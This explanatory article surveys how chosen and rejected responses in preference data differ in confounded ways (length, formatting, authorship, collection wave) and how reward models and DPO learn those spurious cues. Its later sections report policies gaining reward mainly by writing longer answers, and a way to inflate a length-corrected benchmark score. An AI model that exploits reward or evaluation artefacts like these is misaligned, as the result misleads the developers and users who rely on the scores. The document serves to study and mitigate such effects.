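# Confounded differences between chosen and rejected responses in preference data

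## What does a preference pair tell a model, and what does it leave open?

Preference data consist of *preference pairs*. Each pair contains a prompt and two responses to it, the one a judge liked better (the *chosen* response) and the other (the *rejected* response). Developers of language models rely on these data because most requests, including requests for advice, have no single correct reply to train towards, but a person can usually read two replies and pick one. Developers collect thousands of pairs and train a model to favour responses like the chosen ones over responses like the rejected ones.

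Two responses to the same prompt rarely differ in only one way. The better one may be more accurate but also longer, friendlier or more heavily formatted, and the two may come from different models. The label records only which response was preferred, not why, so training on it can reward a property that nobody meant to reward. In a familiar case, a model's answers grow longer without getting better.

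Developers train a model on preference pairs in one of two ways. Some first train a *reward model*, which scores individual responses, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model (the *policy*) to produce high-scoring responses. Others train the policy directly on the pairs, most often with *direct preference optimization* (DPO).

### Where the pairs come from

At first, the judges were people. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), had already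 reported that such comparisons have no unambiguous ground truth, especially when the two outputs are similar, and that labellers who understand the task the same way still disagree.

Language models now do much of the judging. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), a widely used dataset, GPT-4 scored four responses per prompt on several separate aspects. Whether it comes from a person or a model, the label is a judgement made under instructions and often in a hurry. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeller may prefer a longer response because it looks more helpful, or reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Random disagreement of the kind seen in InstructGPT averages out as labels accumulate, but a shared preference for long answers does not.

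The responses usually come from one of three arrangements. In the simplest, a developer samples both from the same model. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025), a study of what makes a pair useful for training, describes a common variant in which the developer samples five responses, scores them with a reward model, and keeps the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as the pair.

A developer can also take the two responses from different models, which produces a dataset that anyone can reuse to train a third model. A judge may label each pair, or the developer may always mark the stronger model's response as chosen. In the second case, knowing which model wrote a response is enough to predict its label perfectly, and any consistent difference in style between the two models also helps predict it.

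The remaining arrangement pairs a reference answer with the model's own. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) start with questions that already have good written answers. They mark those answers as chosen and the current model's answers as rejected, without using a judge. One of their examples asks how commuters in Southampton mostly travel. The reference answer disclaims any current data and names buses, while the model's answer states that 55% go by car. The two responses differ in hedging, use of figures, content and authorship, and all these differences coincide with the label.

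Choosing how much the two responses in a pair should differ involves a trade-off. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, observes that obviously bad rejected responses may teach a model coarse habits of format or refusal but little about subtle truthfulness, while very similar responses make labels noisy and expensive.

### The formulas, and why only differences enter them

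Reward models and DPO usually share one assumption about judges, the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. To train a reward model, developers adjust its scores so as to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, that means minimising

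$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. They began from the reinforcement-learning problem, in which the policy $\pi$ should earn a high reward without drifting far from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$; a number $\beta$ sets how heavily drift counts against it. The policy that solves this problem for a given reward satisfies

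$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term is the *implicit reward*: it measures how much more probable training has made a response. The second is a normalising term that depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains, with each difference of logarithms written as the logarithm of a ratio, is the DPO loss:

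$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The cancellation requires two responses to the same prompt. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) later tried to loosen this restriction in *Relative Preference Optimization* by comparing responses across related prompts.

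Both losses depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 100 points to every score for a given prompt therefore leaves the reward-model loss unchanged. In DPO, the lead is $\beta \ln 6$ if training triples the chosen response's probability and halves the rejected response's. The lead is also $\beta \ln 6$ if training halves the chosen response's probability and divides the rejected response's by 12.

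A preference pair carries no information about whether the chosen response was good. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that a model that normally writes answers worth 9 out of 10 may get worse if it is trained towards chosen answers worth 8, even though the rejected ones were worth 6. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a model can improve by learning from two responses that are both weaker than its own, provided one is better than the other in some informative way. Its controlled experiments support this, including one that uses the number of bold sections in a response as the quality to vary. If a model can learn from a difference in bold sections when an experimenter intends it, it can presumably do so when nobody does. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open language model trained on a mix of pairs built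 on the delta principle and pairs judged by a GPT model, with added steps against length bias because such pipelines tend to promote wordy responses.

### One pair, several explanations

Suppose a user asks whether 91 is a prime number. The chosen response, at 42 words, opens with "Good question!", explains in two bullet points that 91 is 7 × 13 and therefore not prime, and offers to check other numbers. The rejected response is "Yes. Prime." The two responses differ in correctness, length, formatting and warmth.

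Researchers describe such a response by a list of numbers, its *features*, written $\phi(x,y)$. Here four will do: correctness (1 or 0), length in tens of words, bullets (1 or 0) and warmth (1 or 0). The chosen response has features (1, 4.2, 1, 1) and the rejected one (0, 0.2, 0, 0). Chosen minus rejected gives the *feature difference*:

$$\Delta\phi = \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l) = (1,\ 4,\ 1,\ 1).$$

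If a score is a weighted sum of features, with weights $w$, the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one by $w \cdot \Delta\phi$, which here is $w_1 + 4w_2 + w_3 + w_4$. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, show that DPO takes exactly this form when the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of features, up to a constant. Training is then logistic regression on feature differences. This is a simplification, because real networks don't come with a list of features, but it makes the missing information easy to count.

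A lead of 2 points fits the label well, but many sets of weights produce it. A rule that scores only correctness does so with weights (2, 0, 0, 0), and one that scores only length does so with (0, 0.5, 0, 0). Rules that score only bullets or only warmth can produce the same lead, as can an even mixture of all four. So can a rule with weights (−1, 0.75, 0, 0), which takes points off for correctness and makes them up by rewarding length. All these rules give the observed choice a probability of 88% and a loss of 0.127, so the training loss is no reason to prefer any of them. Asking a thousand judges about the same pair would not help much. If 88% of them preferred the chosen response, that would fix the lead at 2, but it would still give only one equation in four unknowns.

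Other pairs can distinguish between the rules. The table shows how much higher each rule scores the chosen response than the rejected one, for the original pair and four more. The judge picks the correct answer in all five. A positive number means the rule predicts the judge's choice, zero means it favors neither response, and a negative number means it predicts the wrong one.

| Scoring rule | Original pair (1, 4, 1, 1) | Correct answer is shorter (1, −4, 0, 0) | Correct answer is plain, wrong one bulleted (1, 0, −1, 0) | Correct answer is curt, wrong one warm (1, 0, 0, −1) | Only correctness differs (1, 0, 0, 0) |
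|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Length | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bullets | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Warmth | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Even mixture | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Length minus correctness | 2 | −4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The length rule fails on the pair whose correct answer is shorter, the bullets rule on the pair whose correct answer is plain, and the warmth rule on the pair whose correct answer is curt. The pair that differs only in correctness eliminates the perverse rule, but the three single-feature rules score both of its answers equally. The even mixture is harder to eliminate because it gets none of these pairs wrong. Refuting it outright takes a pair in which a correct, short, plain and curt answer beats a wrong, long, bulleted and warm one. The mixture gives the correct answer a lead of −1 on that pair.

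Even then, some weight on length can survive. A rule with weights (1.4, 0.05, 0.2, 0.2) agrees with the judge on every pair so far, including the one that rules out the even mixture, yet it still rewards padding. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong post about the work of Moya and colleagues, explains why geometrically. A strict preference only confines the weights to one side of a plane, whereas a *tie*, a pair of equally good responses, places them on the plane. If the judge is indifferent between two correct answers with the feature difference (0, 4, 1, 1), the lead must be zero. The surviving rule gives a lead of 0.6, so the tie rules it out. The post also notes that developers can build pairs in which the better answer is deliberately shorter or curter only for features they can name and measure. The four features omit many differences between the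 prime-number responses, such as the multiplication sign in one and the opening "Yes" in the other.

### Core, spurious and confounded

The designer, not the label, determines which of the four features should count. For a homework helper it is presumably correctness, which makes correctness a *core feature*, one that the designer wants the preference to track. Length, bullets and warmth are then *spurious features*, because they correlate with the label in the data but the designer does not want them to determine it. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) in this way splits the lead into a core part and a spurious part. For the even mixture on the original pair, the core part is 0.5 and the spurious part is 1.5, so three quarters of the lead comes from spurious features.

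A *confounded difference* is a difference between chosen and rejected responses that varies together with other differences, so their separate effects cannot be determined from the labels. If every pair in a dataset had the differences (1, 4, 1, 1), all four would be confounded, and a million such pairs would be consistent with the same rules as one pair. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small simulated worlds to study this. In one, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and halts, still water coincides with success, and a reward model fitted to comparisons of those recordings may reward still water. An agent trained on that reward could then stop anywhere, whether or not it had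 reached the goal.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on what somebody wants. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that very few of the machine-learning papers they reviewed rely on that definition. Researchers object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, because it fails on new data, because a human would not use it, or because it does harm. These reasons can conflict. If human judges like warm answers, a model that rewards warmth matches their preference, but its designer may still consider warmth irrelevant to arithmetic. In a service for talking with recently bereaved people, warmth could well be central to the task.

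The definition in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* contains a related tension. Its features are spurious by design and may well influence annotators, yet the analysis assumes that changing a spurious feature while holding the core features fixed leaves human preferences unchanged. That assumption fits a judge who attends only to correctness, in data where correct answers happen to be long. If the judge enjoys long answers, the assumption fails because length does cause the label, and the designer is objecting to the judge's taste. The prime-number pair looks the same with either judge.

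A feature can also be partly informative. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish features that are irrelevant to a label from features that are necessary but not sufficient for it. A director's name in a film review is irrelevant, since changing it doesn't change the verdict. The word "not" is necessary, since deleting it may reverse the meaning, but its presence alone does not make a review negative. When they removed features of the necessary kind from a model's internal representation, performance fell significantly. Length in the prime-number example lies somewhere between the two. Cutting the greeting and the offer of further help would shorten the answer without affecting the mathematics, but showing that 91 is 7 × 13 takes words, and cutting that step would make the answer worse.

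## In what ways do chosen and rejected responses differ in real datasets?

The prime-number pair differs in four ways by design. Real datasets don't come with a list of the differences between chosen and rejected responses, so an auditor has to find them first.

### Equal averages can hide a usable cue

The simplest audit compares averages. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) does this for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of about 169,000 human choices between two replies from an assistant. Chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a gap of about three words. Refusal rates were 72–73% for both, and politeness markers were about equally common. Judging by these averages, neither length nor refusal seems to be a strong clue to which response was chosen.

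When Oprea and Bâra gave a reward model the length of each response as an extra input, the share of test pairs it ranked correctly rose from 72% to 75%. Adding a refusal indicator instead raised the share to 74%, even though chosen and rejected responses had nearly identical refusal rates. Adding length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt together raised it to 83%.

Length can predict which response was chosen even when chosen and rejected responses have the same average length. If the chosen response is 10 characters longer in nine pairs out of ten and 90 characters shorter in the tenth, the average difference is zero, yet picking the longer response is right 90% of the time. The average difference can also be zero when longer responses are chosen on one kind of prompt and shorter ones on another. Length then predicts the label for any model that can tell the prompts apart. Oprea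 and Bâra favour the second kind of explanation, in which features that look weak alone become useful in combination.

Their gain from length is small, and they report no error bars. The gain also doesn't measure everything length contributes, since a model that reads the text can already estimate length. They don't say whether the character counts include the earlier conversation, which both replies share. If the counts do include it, the 16-character gap is a larger fraction of the replies than it seems.

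### Searching for surface patterns

To compare averages, an auditor must also decide in advance which features to measure. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose the features instead. They showed GPT-4o batches of examples without their labels and asked for surface patterns, such as whether a response exceeds 300 words. Each pattern was written as a line of Python that returns true or false for any text. After repairing faulty code and merging near-duplicates, they ran every pattern on every example and tested whether it was associated with a label. A pattern had to pass a significance test corrected for the number of patterns tried, then pass again on held-out examples.

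They applied this search to RewardBench 2, a benchmark for testing reward models, one subset at a time. They report odds ratios, which are easier to read as percentages. In the subset called Ties, 84% of responses much longer than their prompt are rejected, or odds of 5.25 to 1. The odds ratio is 2, so the remaining responses have half those odds, which means about 72% of them are rejected. The last column of the table shows the same conversion for other patterns.

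| Subset | Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Share with that label when the pattern is present | Share when it is absent (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Response over 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 | 82% | 42% |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 | 81% | 41% |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 | 89% | 24% |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 86% | 21% |
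| Factuality | Markdown section headers | Chosen | 2.83 | 47% | 24% |
| Ties | Response much longer than prompt | Rejected | 2.00 | 84% | 72% |
| Ties | Word counts of prompt and response differ by more than three | Rejected | 1.94 | 78% | 65% |

In a sixth subset, Precise IF, none of 95 candidate patterns passed. The subset may have no surface cues, or it may have cues that can't be expressed in a line of Python.

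Word counts predict the label even in Ties, which Ravuru and Srivastava describe as length-neutral by construction (and elsewhere as label-neutral). They connect this with the known tendency of reward models to favour length, but in both Ties and Focus the longer responses are the rejected ones, so a reward model that favours length would lose points there.

A pattern can have a high odds ratio without being spurious. The largest in the study, 161, is for refusal phrases in replies to prompts about personal information, where the benchmark may be meant to reward refusal. In Ties, the names of the Harry Potter houses are associated with chosen responses at an odds ratio of 3.60. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to annotation noise, but a simpler guess is that some prompt asks for the houses and the names are the right answer.

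The patterns also overlap. The strongest ones in Focus include responses over 300 words, responses over 350 words, more than three bullet points, more than five colons and the phrase "In summary,". A long, formatted answer is likely to have most of these at once. Each odds ratio comes from a separate test, so the list can't be used to tell which differences matter when the others are held fixed.

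This analysis did not include a reward model, so it identifies cues that a model could use without showing whether any model uses them. Ravuru and Srivastava did test for use in another setting, with two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They edited each pattern out of the text and checked whether the prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither showed a reliable response to the pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, although that test had only 27 edited examples.

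### Describing differences that are hard to count

Simple code can't detect some differences between responses, such as whether an answer takes a stance. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) look for such differences with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few components at a time. They turn each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and train the autoencoder on the difference between the two embeddings in each pair. A language model then reads the pairs in which a given component is most active and briefly describes what separates the two responses. The result resembles the feature difference $\Delta\phi$, except that nobody has to list the features beforehand.

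In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) tried a modified version on PRISM and COMMUNITY, two datasets of people's conversations with chatbots. They allowed 32 components, with about four active for any one pair. In PRISM, the descriptions included one-word replies and disclaimers about being an AI. In COMMUNITY, the six descriptions that best matched their components all described the same contrast, between lists and continuous prose. Lists are also unevenly spread in the Skywork preference data, as is jargon.

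Verhoeven and colleagues had difficulty reproducing the features that Movva and colleagues reported, whichever embedding model or settings they used. Many components had near-identical descriptions. The descriptions are therefore better treated as leads than as a list of the differences in a dataset, and the number of components is a poor guide to how many separate differences there are.

### Hallucinations added to reference answers

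Sometimes the way developers built a dataset explains how its chosen and rejected responses differ. POVID, a dataset for models that answer questions about images, is an extreme case. Its developers used standard answers as the chosen responses and made the rejected ones by inserting hallucinations, statements that do not match the image. A reward model trained on these pairs should learn to check the text against the image.

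In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained and tested a reward model on POVID with the images removed. It still picked the chosen response in 99.5% of held-out pairs, compared with 100% with images. The material inserted into rejected responses often describes things the question did not ask about, so a model can learn that irrelevant description means a bad answer, whether or not the description is true. In one example, they slightly reworded both responses, and the models with and without images both scored the wrong one higher.

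They ran the same comparison on two other image datasets. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V judged four responses to each instruction, and in RLHF-V, people corrected errors in a model's responses. Reward models given no images reached 85.4% and 85.5%, compared with 87.1% and 87.0% with images. These figures alone do not prove that the models relied on a shortcut, since one answer can be clearer or more helpful than another regardless of the image. That explanation is less convincing for POVID, where the intended difference is whether the text matches the image.

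The reward model trained on POVID with images did poorly on other datasets, scoring 60.0% on VLFeedback and 47.8% on RLHF-V, where guessing would give 50%. A shortage of data does not explain this, because a model trained on only 3,000 VLFeedback instructions averaged 78.8% on the two datasets it had not seen, while the POVID model, trained on 16,000 instructions, averaged 53.9%.

Length explains little of the text-only models' success. The chosen response is longer in 31.5% of POVID pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs. Always picking the shorter response in POVID would therefore be right at most 68.5% of the time, far below the text-only accuracy of 99.5%. When Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test sets, the text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly.

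They also tried to reduce the shortcut without naming it. Alongside the normal reward model they trained a text-only one, and they weighted each pair by

$$\frac{L_t}{L + L_t},$$

where $L_t$ is the text-only model's loss on the pair and $L$ is the normal model's loss. Pairs that the text alone settles receive little weight. Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data slipped from 91.4% to 90.2%. This is good evidence that text-only cues had been getting in the way of a more general skill. The method depends on having something to remove, however. An image can be taken away cleanly, but it is much harder to strip the tone from a written answer and leave its content.

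### Which model wrote the response

When the chosen response is always the stronger model's response or a reference answer, its author's habits, such as a stock opening or frequent headings, predict the label. Having people judge each pair weakens the link between author and label, but PRISM shows that it doesn't always eliminate it.

PRISM contains conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models. On the first turn, each person saw up to four responses from different models and rated them from 1 to 100. The model with the highest-rated response then supplied all the responses for the rest of the conversation. Verhoeven and colleagues used these data to study what reward models memorise.

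They trained 25 reward models from the same small Llama model, each on a different selection of the users. Every preference pair was in the training data of 20 reward models and absent from the data of the other five. *Counterfactual memorisation* is the difference that seeing the pair makes to the average probability of the recorded choice:

$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w \succ y_l) \mid \text{pair in training data}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w \succ y_l) \mid \text{pair not in training data}\big].$$

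If the 20 models trained on a pair give the recorded choice a probability of 0.9 and the other five give it 0.3, the score is 0.6, and the 20 models get the pair right only because they trained on it. A score near zero can mean that models do well on the pair whether or not they trained on it, or that they do badly in both cases, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analysed the two probabilities separately. They then trained a small network to predict the score and both probabilities from properties of the pair, and calculated how much each property contributed to the predictions. The properties included 84 features of each response, such as length, politeness and emotion, as well as information about the users and the models.

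In PRISM, the identity of the responding models contributed most to predicted memorisation, averaging 0.45, against 0.25 for the strength of the user's preference and 0.20 for length and complexity. The reward models were not given the names of the responding models, so the signal must have come from the text. When a user preferred a response from a generally unpopular model, the reward models did moderately worse on pairs they had trained on and much worse on pairs they had not.

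Authorship isn't a wholly spurious signal here, because a popular model may be popular for writing better answers, and the reward models ranked the 21 models much as users did. But a reward model that relies on authorship will misjudge a good answer from a weak model, and may be little help with a model outside the original 21. The analysis cannot separate style from quality. Verhoeven and colleagues describe their results as associations and say that establishing causes would require controlled edits inside the reward models.

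The reward models also did well on unseen pairs whose chosen response was longer or more complex, but had to memorise pairs whose chosen response was shorter or simpler. They generalised to pairs where the compliant answer was chosen, but had to memorise those where the refusal was chosen. They memorised pairs with a strong preference more than pairs with a weak one, which Verhoeven and colleagues consider a waste of capacity. In PRISM this is partly because the training loss took the strength of preference into account, but the same pattern appeared in COMMUNITY, where the loss did not.

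Parts of the set-up favour memorisation. Training ran for three passes over the data, although accuracy on held-out pairs peaked after one, and the final models ranked only 63% of held-out PRISM pairs correctly. Each held-out estimate used five models, so the scores for individual pairs are noisy. However, a smaller-scale rerun with a model three times as large led to the same conclusions.

### When and from whom the labels came

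In COMMUNITY one Llama model wrote all four responses on every turn, so authorship cannot predict the label. Here the strength of preference contributed most to predicted memorisation, followed by user characteristics. User characteristics mattered mainly because the reward models did poorly on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and other users in English proficiency or conversation topics, but nearly all of the group had joined in a second recruitment wave, which aimed to bring in less educated participants. They conclude that the reward models had memorised an artefact of how the data were collected.

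That conclusion is itself confounded, because the second wave and the least educated group largely overlap. About 13% of all users were in both. Only about 2% were in the least educated group but from the first wave, and about 1% joined in the second wave with more education. The effect could therefore come from the wave, education or something else these users share. Ruling out language skills and topics narrows the possibilities but does not show that recruitment is the cause.

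Unlike length or authorship, collection wave is the same for both responses in a pair, because both go to the same user, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry loss. A reward model can exploit the wave only indirectly, by detecting signs of it in the prompt and weighing the responses differently as a result. If one wave of users liked long answers and the other liked short ones, an audit that pooled them might find no average difference in length between chosen and rejected responses, while a reward model could learn both preferences.

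## How much of what models learn from preferences is response length?

Response length is easy to measure, and researchers have studied it for longer than almost any other difference between chosen and rejected responses. In experiments from 2023, longer answers accounted for roughly half to nearly all of the reward that language models gained in training. Newer reward models seem to rely on length much less, and some now score correct answers too low when they are long.

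### Early checks in summarization

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. A longer summary can cover more of a post, so they tried to limit the effect of length by keeping only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens (words or parts of words). The models still learned to write longer summaries. People preferred the largest model's summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time, or about 65% after a correction for length. Length also explained about a third of this model's advantage over one that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

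Stiennon and colleagues' reward model favoured length more than people did. They had labellers make small edits that improved a summary, then asked other people to compare the two versions. When the edit shortened the summary, people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time and the reward model 62.6%. Across all the edits, the rates were close, at 84.1% for people and 82.8% for the reward model.

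*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) addressed length by changing the instructions to labellers rather than correcting their judgments afterwards. It asked them to imagine that each summary had a budget equal to its own length, and to pick the one that used its budget better. With these instructions, length had no significant effect on judged quality.

### Reward gained by writing more

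In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from longer responses. They trained reward models and policies on three datasets, using 7-billion-parameter Llama models, which are small and old by current standards.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Long-form questions | Technical questions | Conversation |
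| Source of labels | Human judges | Upvotes | Prompts written to produce a better and a worse response |
| Pairs in which the longer response is chosen | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain at fixed length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
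| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To calculate the share of the reward gain that came at fixed length, they sorted responses from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide. Responses in the same bucket have nearly the same length, so a rise in their average score must come from something other than length. They averaged these rises, weighting fuller buckets more, and divided the result by the overall rise in reward. Suppose short answers score 0 and long ones score 1, and training increases the share of long answers from 20% to 80%. The average reward rises by 0.6, but the average score within each bucket stays the same, so none of the gain comes at fixed length.

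The 2% for WebGPT is less precise than it looks because training lengthened the answers so much that few length buckets held responses from both before and after. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so training could not lengthen them much. The method also counts useful detail as length when it takes extra words.

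Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with one that ignored everything except length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

This reward is highest when a response has the target length $L$, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Policies trained on it beat the starting model about as often as policies trained on the learned reward did, according to a panel of simulated judges built on OpenAI models.

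Even if the judges liked long answers, that does not fully explain the win rates. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight WebGPT answers from the starting model and kept the longest, these averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. The policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. They suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetitive padding and encouraged fuller description. A reward based on length can therefore improve answers in other ways, so the matching win rates do not prove that training on the learned reward only made answers longer.

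### Why they blamed the reward model

To find the cause, Singhal and colleagues intervened at different stages of training. In the reinforcement-learning stage, they strengthened the penalty for drifting from the starting model, left out very long responses, subtracted points for length and rescaled the rewards. On WebGPT, the changes that worked cut the average response from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128, while some other runs failed to learn. In every successful run, responses were still longer than the starting model's, and length still accounted for a similar share of the reward gain. This pointed to the reward model as the cause.

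The next step was to balance the preference data so that, for any given difference in length, the chosen response was longer as often as it was shorter. This had very different effects on the three datasets. On WebGPT, it removed the correlation with length but reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, it barely changed the correlation. On Stack, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, yet the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat the ordinary policy in 57% of comparisons.

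Another change added pairs that ranked a rejected response to the right question above a chosen response to a different question. This brought the correlations down to between 0.35 and 0.43 with no loss of accuracy, even though it did not target length.

Finally, they tracked how far the reward model scored each chosen response above its rejected partner during training. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, so the model was learning little from them. When it made a confident prediction, it usually scored the longer response higher, including when the shorter one was the chosen response. Length seems to have been an easy pattern to learn when the rest of the preference was hard. Consistent with this, WebGPT had the mildest skew towards long responses of the three datasets, but its reward model had the strongest correlation with length.

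Reinforcement learning does not automatically lengthen responses. The scores of a reward model trained on harmlessness data correlated negatively with length, at about −0.3, and reinforcement learning with that model did not make responses longer. DPO lengthened responses on all three datasets.

### How a slight skew grows

A small weight on length can have a large effect once a policy optimises for it. One of the scoring rules for the prime-number example gave 1.4 points for correctness and 0.05 for every ten words. If two answers are otherwise equal but one is ten words longer, that rule predicts a 51% chance that the longer one is preferred, which would be hard to notice in preference data. But a policy can gain 1.4 points by adding 280 words, as much as it would gain by being correct.

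*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of growth in Reddit summarization. Preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones, but reinforcement learning roughly doubled the length of the policy's summaries. Averaging the scores of five reward models did not prevent this. Although the five started from separately pretrained language models and disagreed about many unfamiliar responses, they all scored longer summaries higher. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved outside the range of the preference data, and that all five models extrapolated in the same wrong direction there.

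In data on helpfulness, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists, but after training the share was around 50%. The data may still have contained a preference for lists, because equal averages can hide a usable cue, as the HH-RLHF audit showed. The direction of the change depends on the reward. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

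### Comparing models as if their answers were equally long

Length can also distort tests that compare finished models. In AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 model compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model's own win rate rose from 50% to 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when it was asked to be concise.

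They set out to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, they fitted

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right).$$

The $\theta$ terms represent each model's general strength. In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences in length, and $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length sways the judge. The tanh function makes the effect level off as the difference grows. The last term allows for instructions that suit one model better than the other.

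Setting the length term to zero gives the corrected win rate. Suppose the model terms add up to −0.4, the instruction term is zero, $\phi_{m,b}$ is 1, and the answer is one standard deviation longer. The length term is then 0.76, and the predicted chance of winning is 59%, compared with 40% without the length term.

With this correction, the baseline's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise and detailed prompts. A version of GPT-4 that gave short answers rose 20 places on the leaderboard, while some open models tuned on preferences dropped eight places. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase was not quite significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07).

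The correction estimates the effect of length statistically instead of comparing answers rewritten to equal length. If a model writes more on the instructions where it has more to contribute, the regression may attribute some of that quality to length and remove it. Someone can also exploit the method by cutting a model's weak answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributes the losses to shortness. Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4 outputs that won only 3.7% of comparisons, and the corrected win rate was 25.9%. Limiting the size of $\phi_{m,b}$ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

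### Newer reward models and judges

The bias toward longer responses has weakened in recent reward models and sometimes reversed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer averaging 184 words, a correct one averaging 171, and a lengthened correct one averaging 477. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer has been lengthened.

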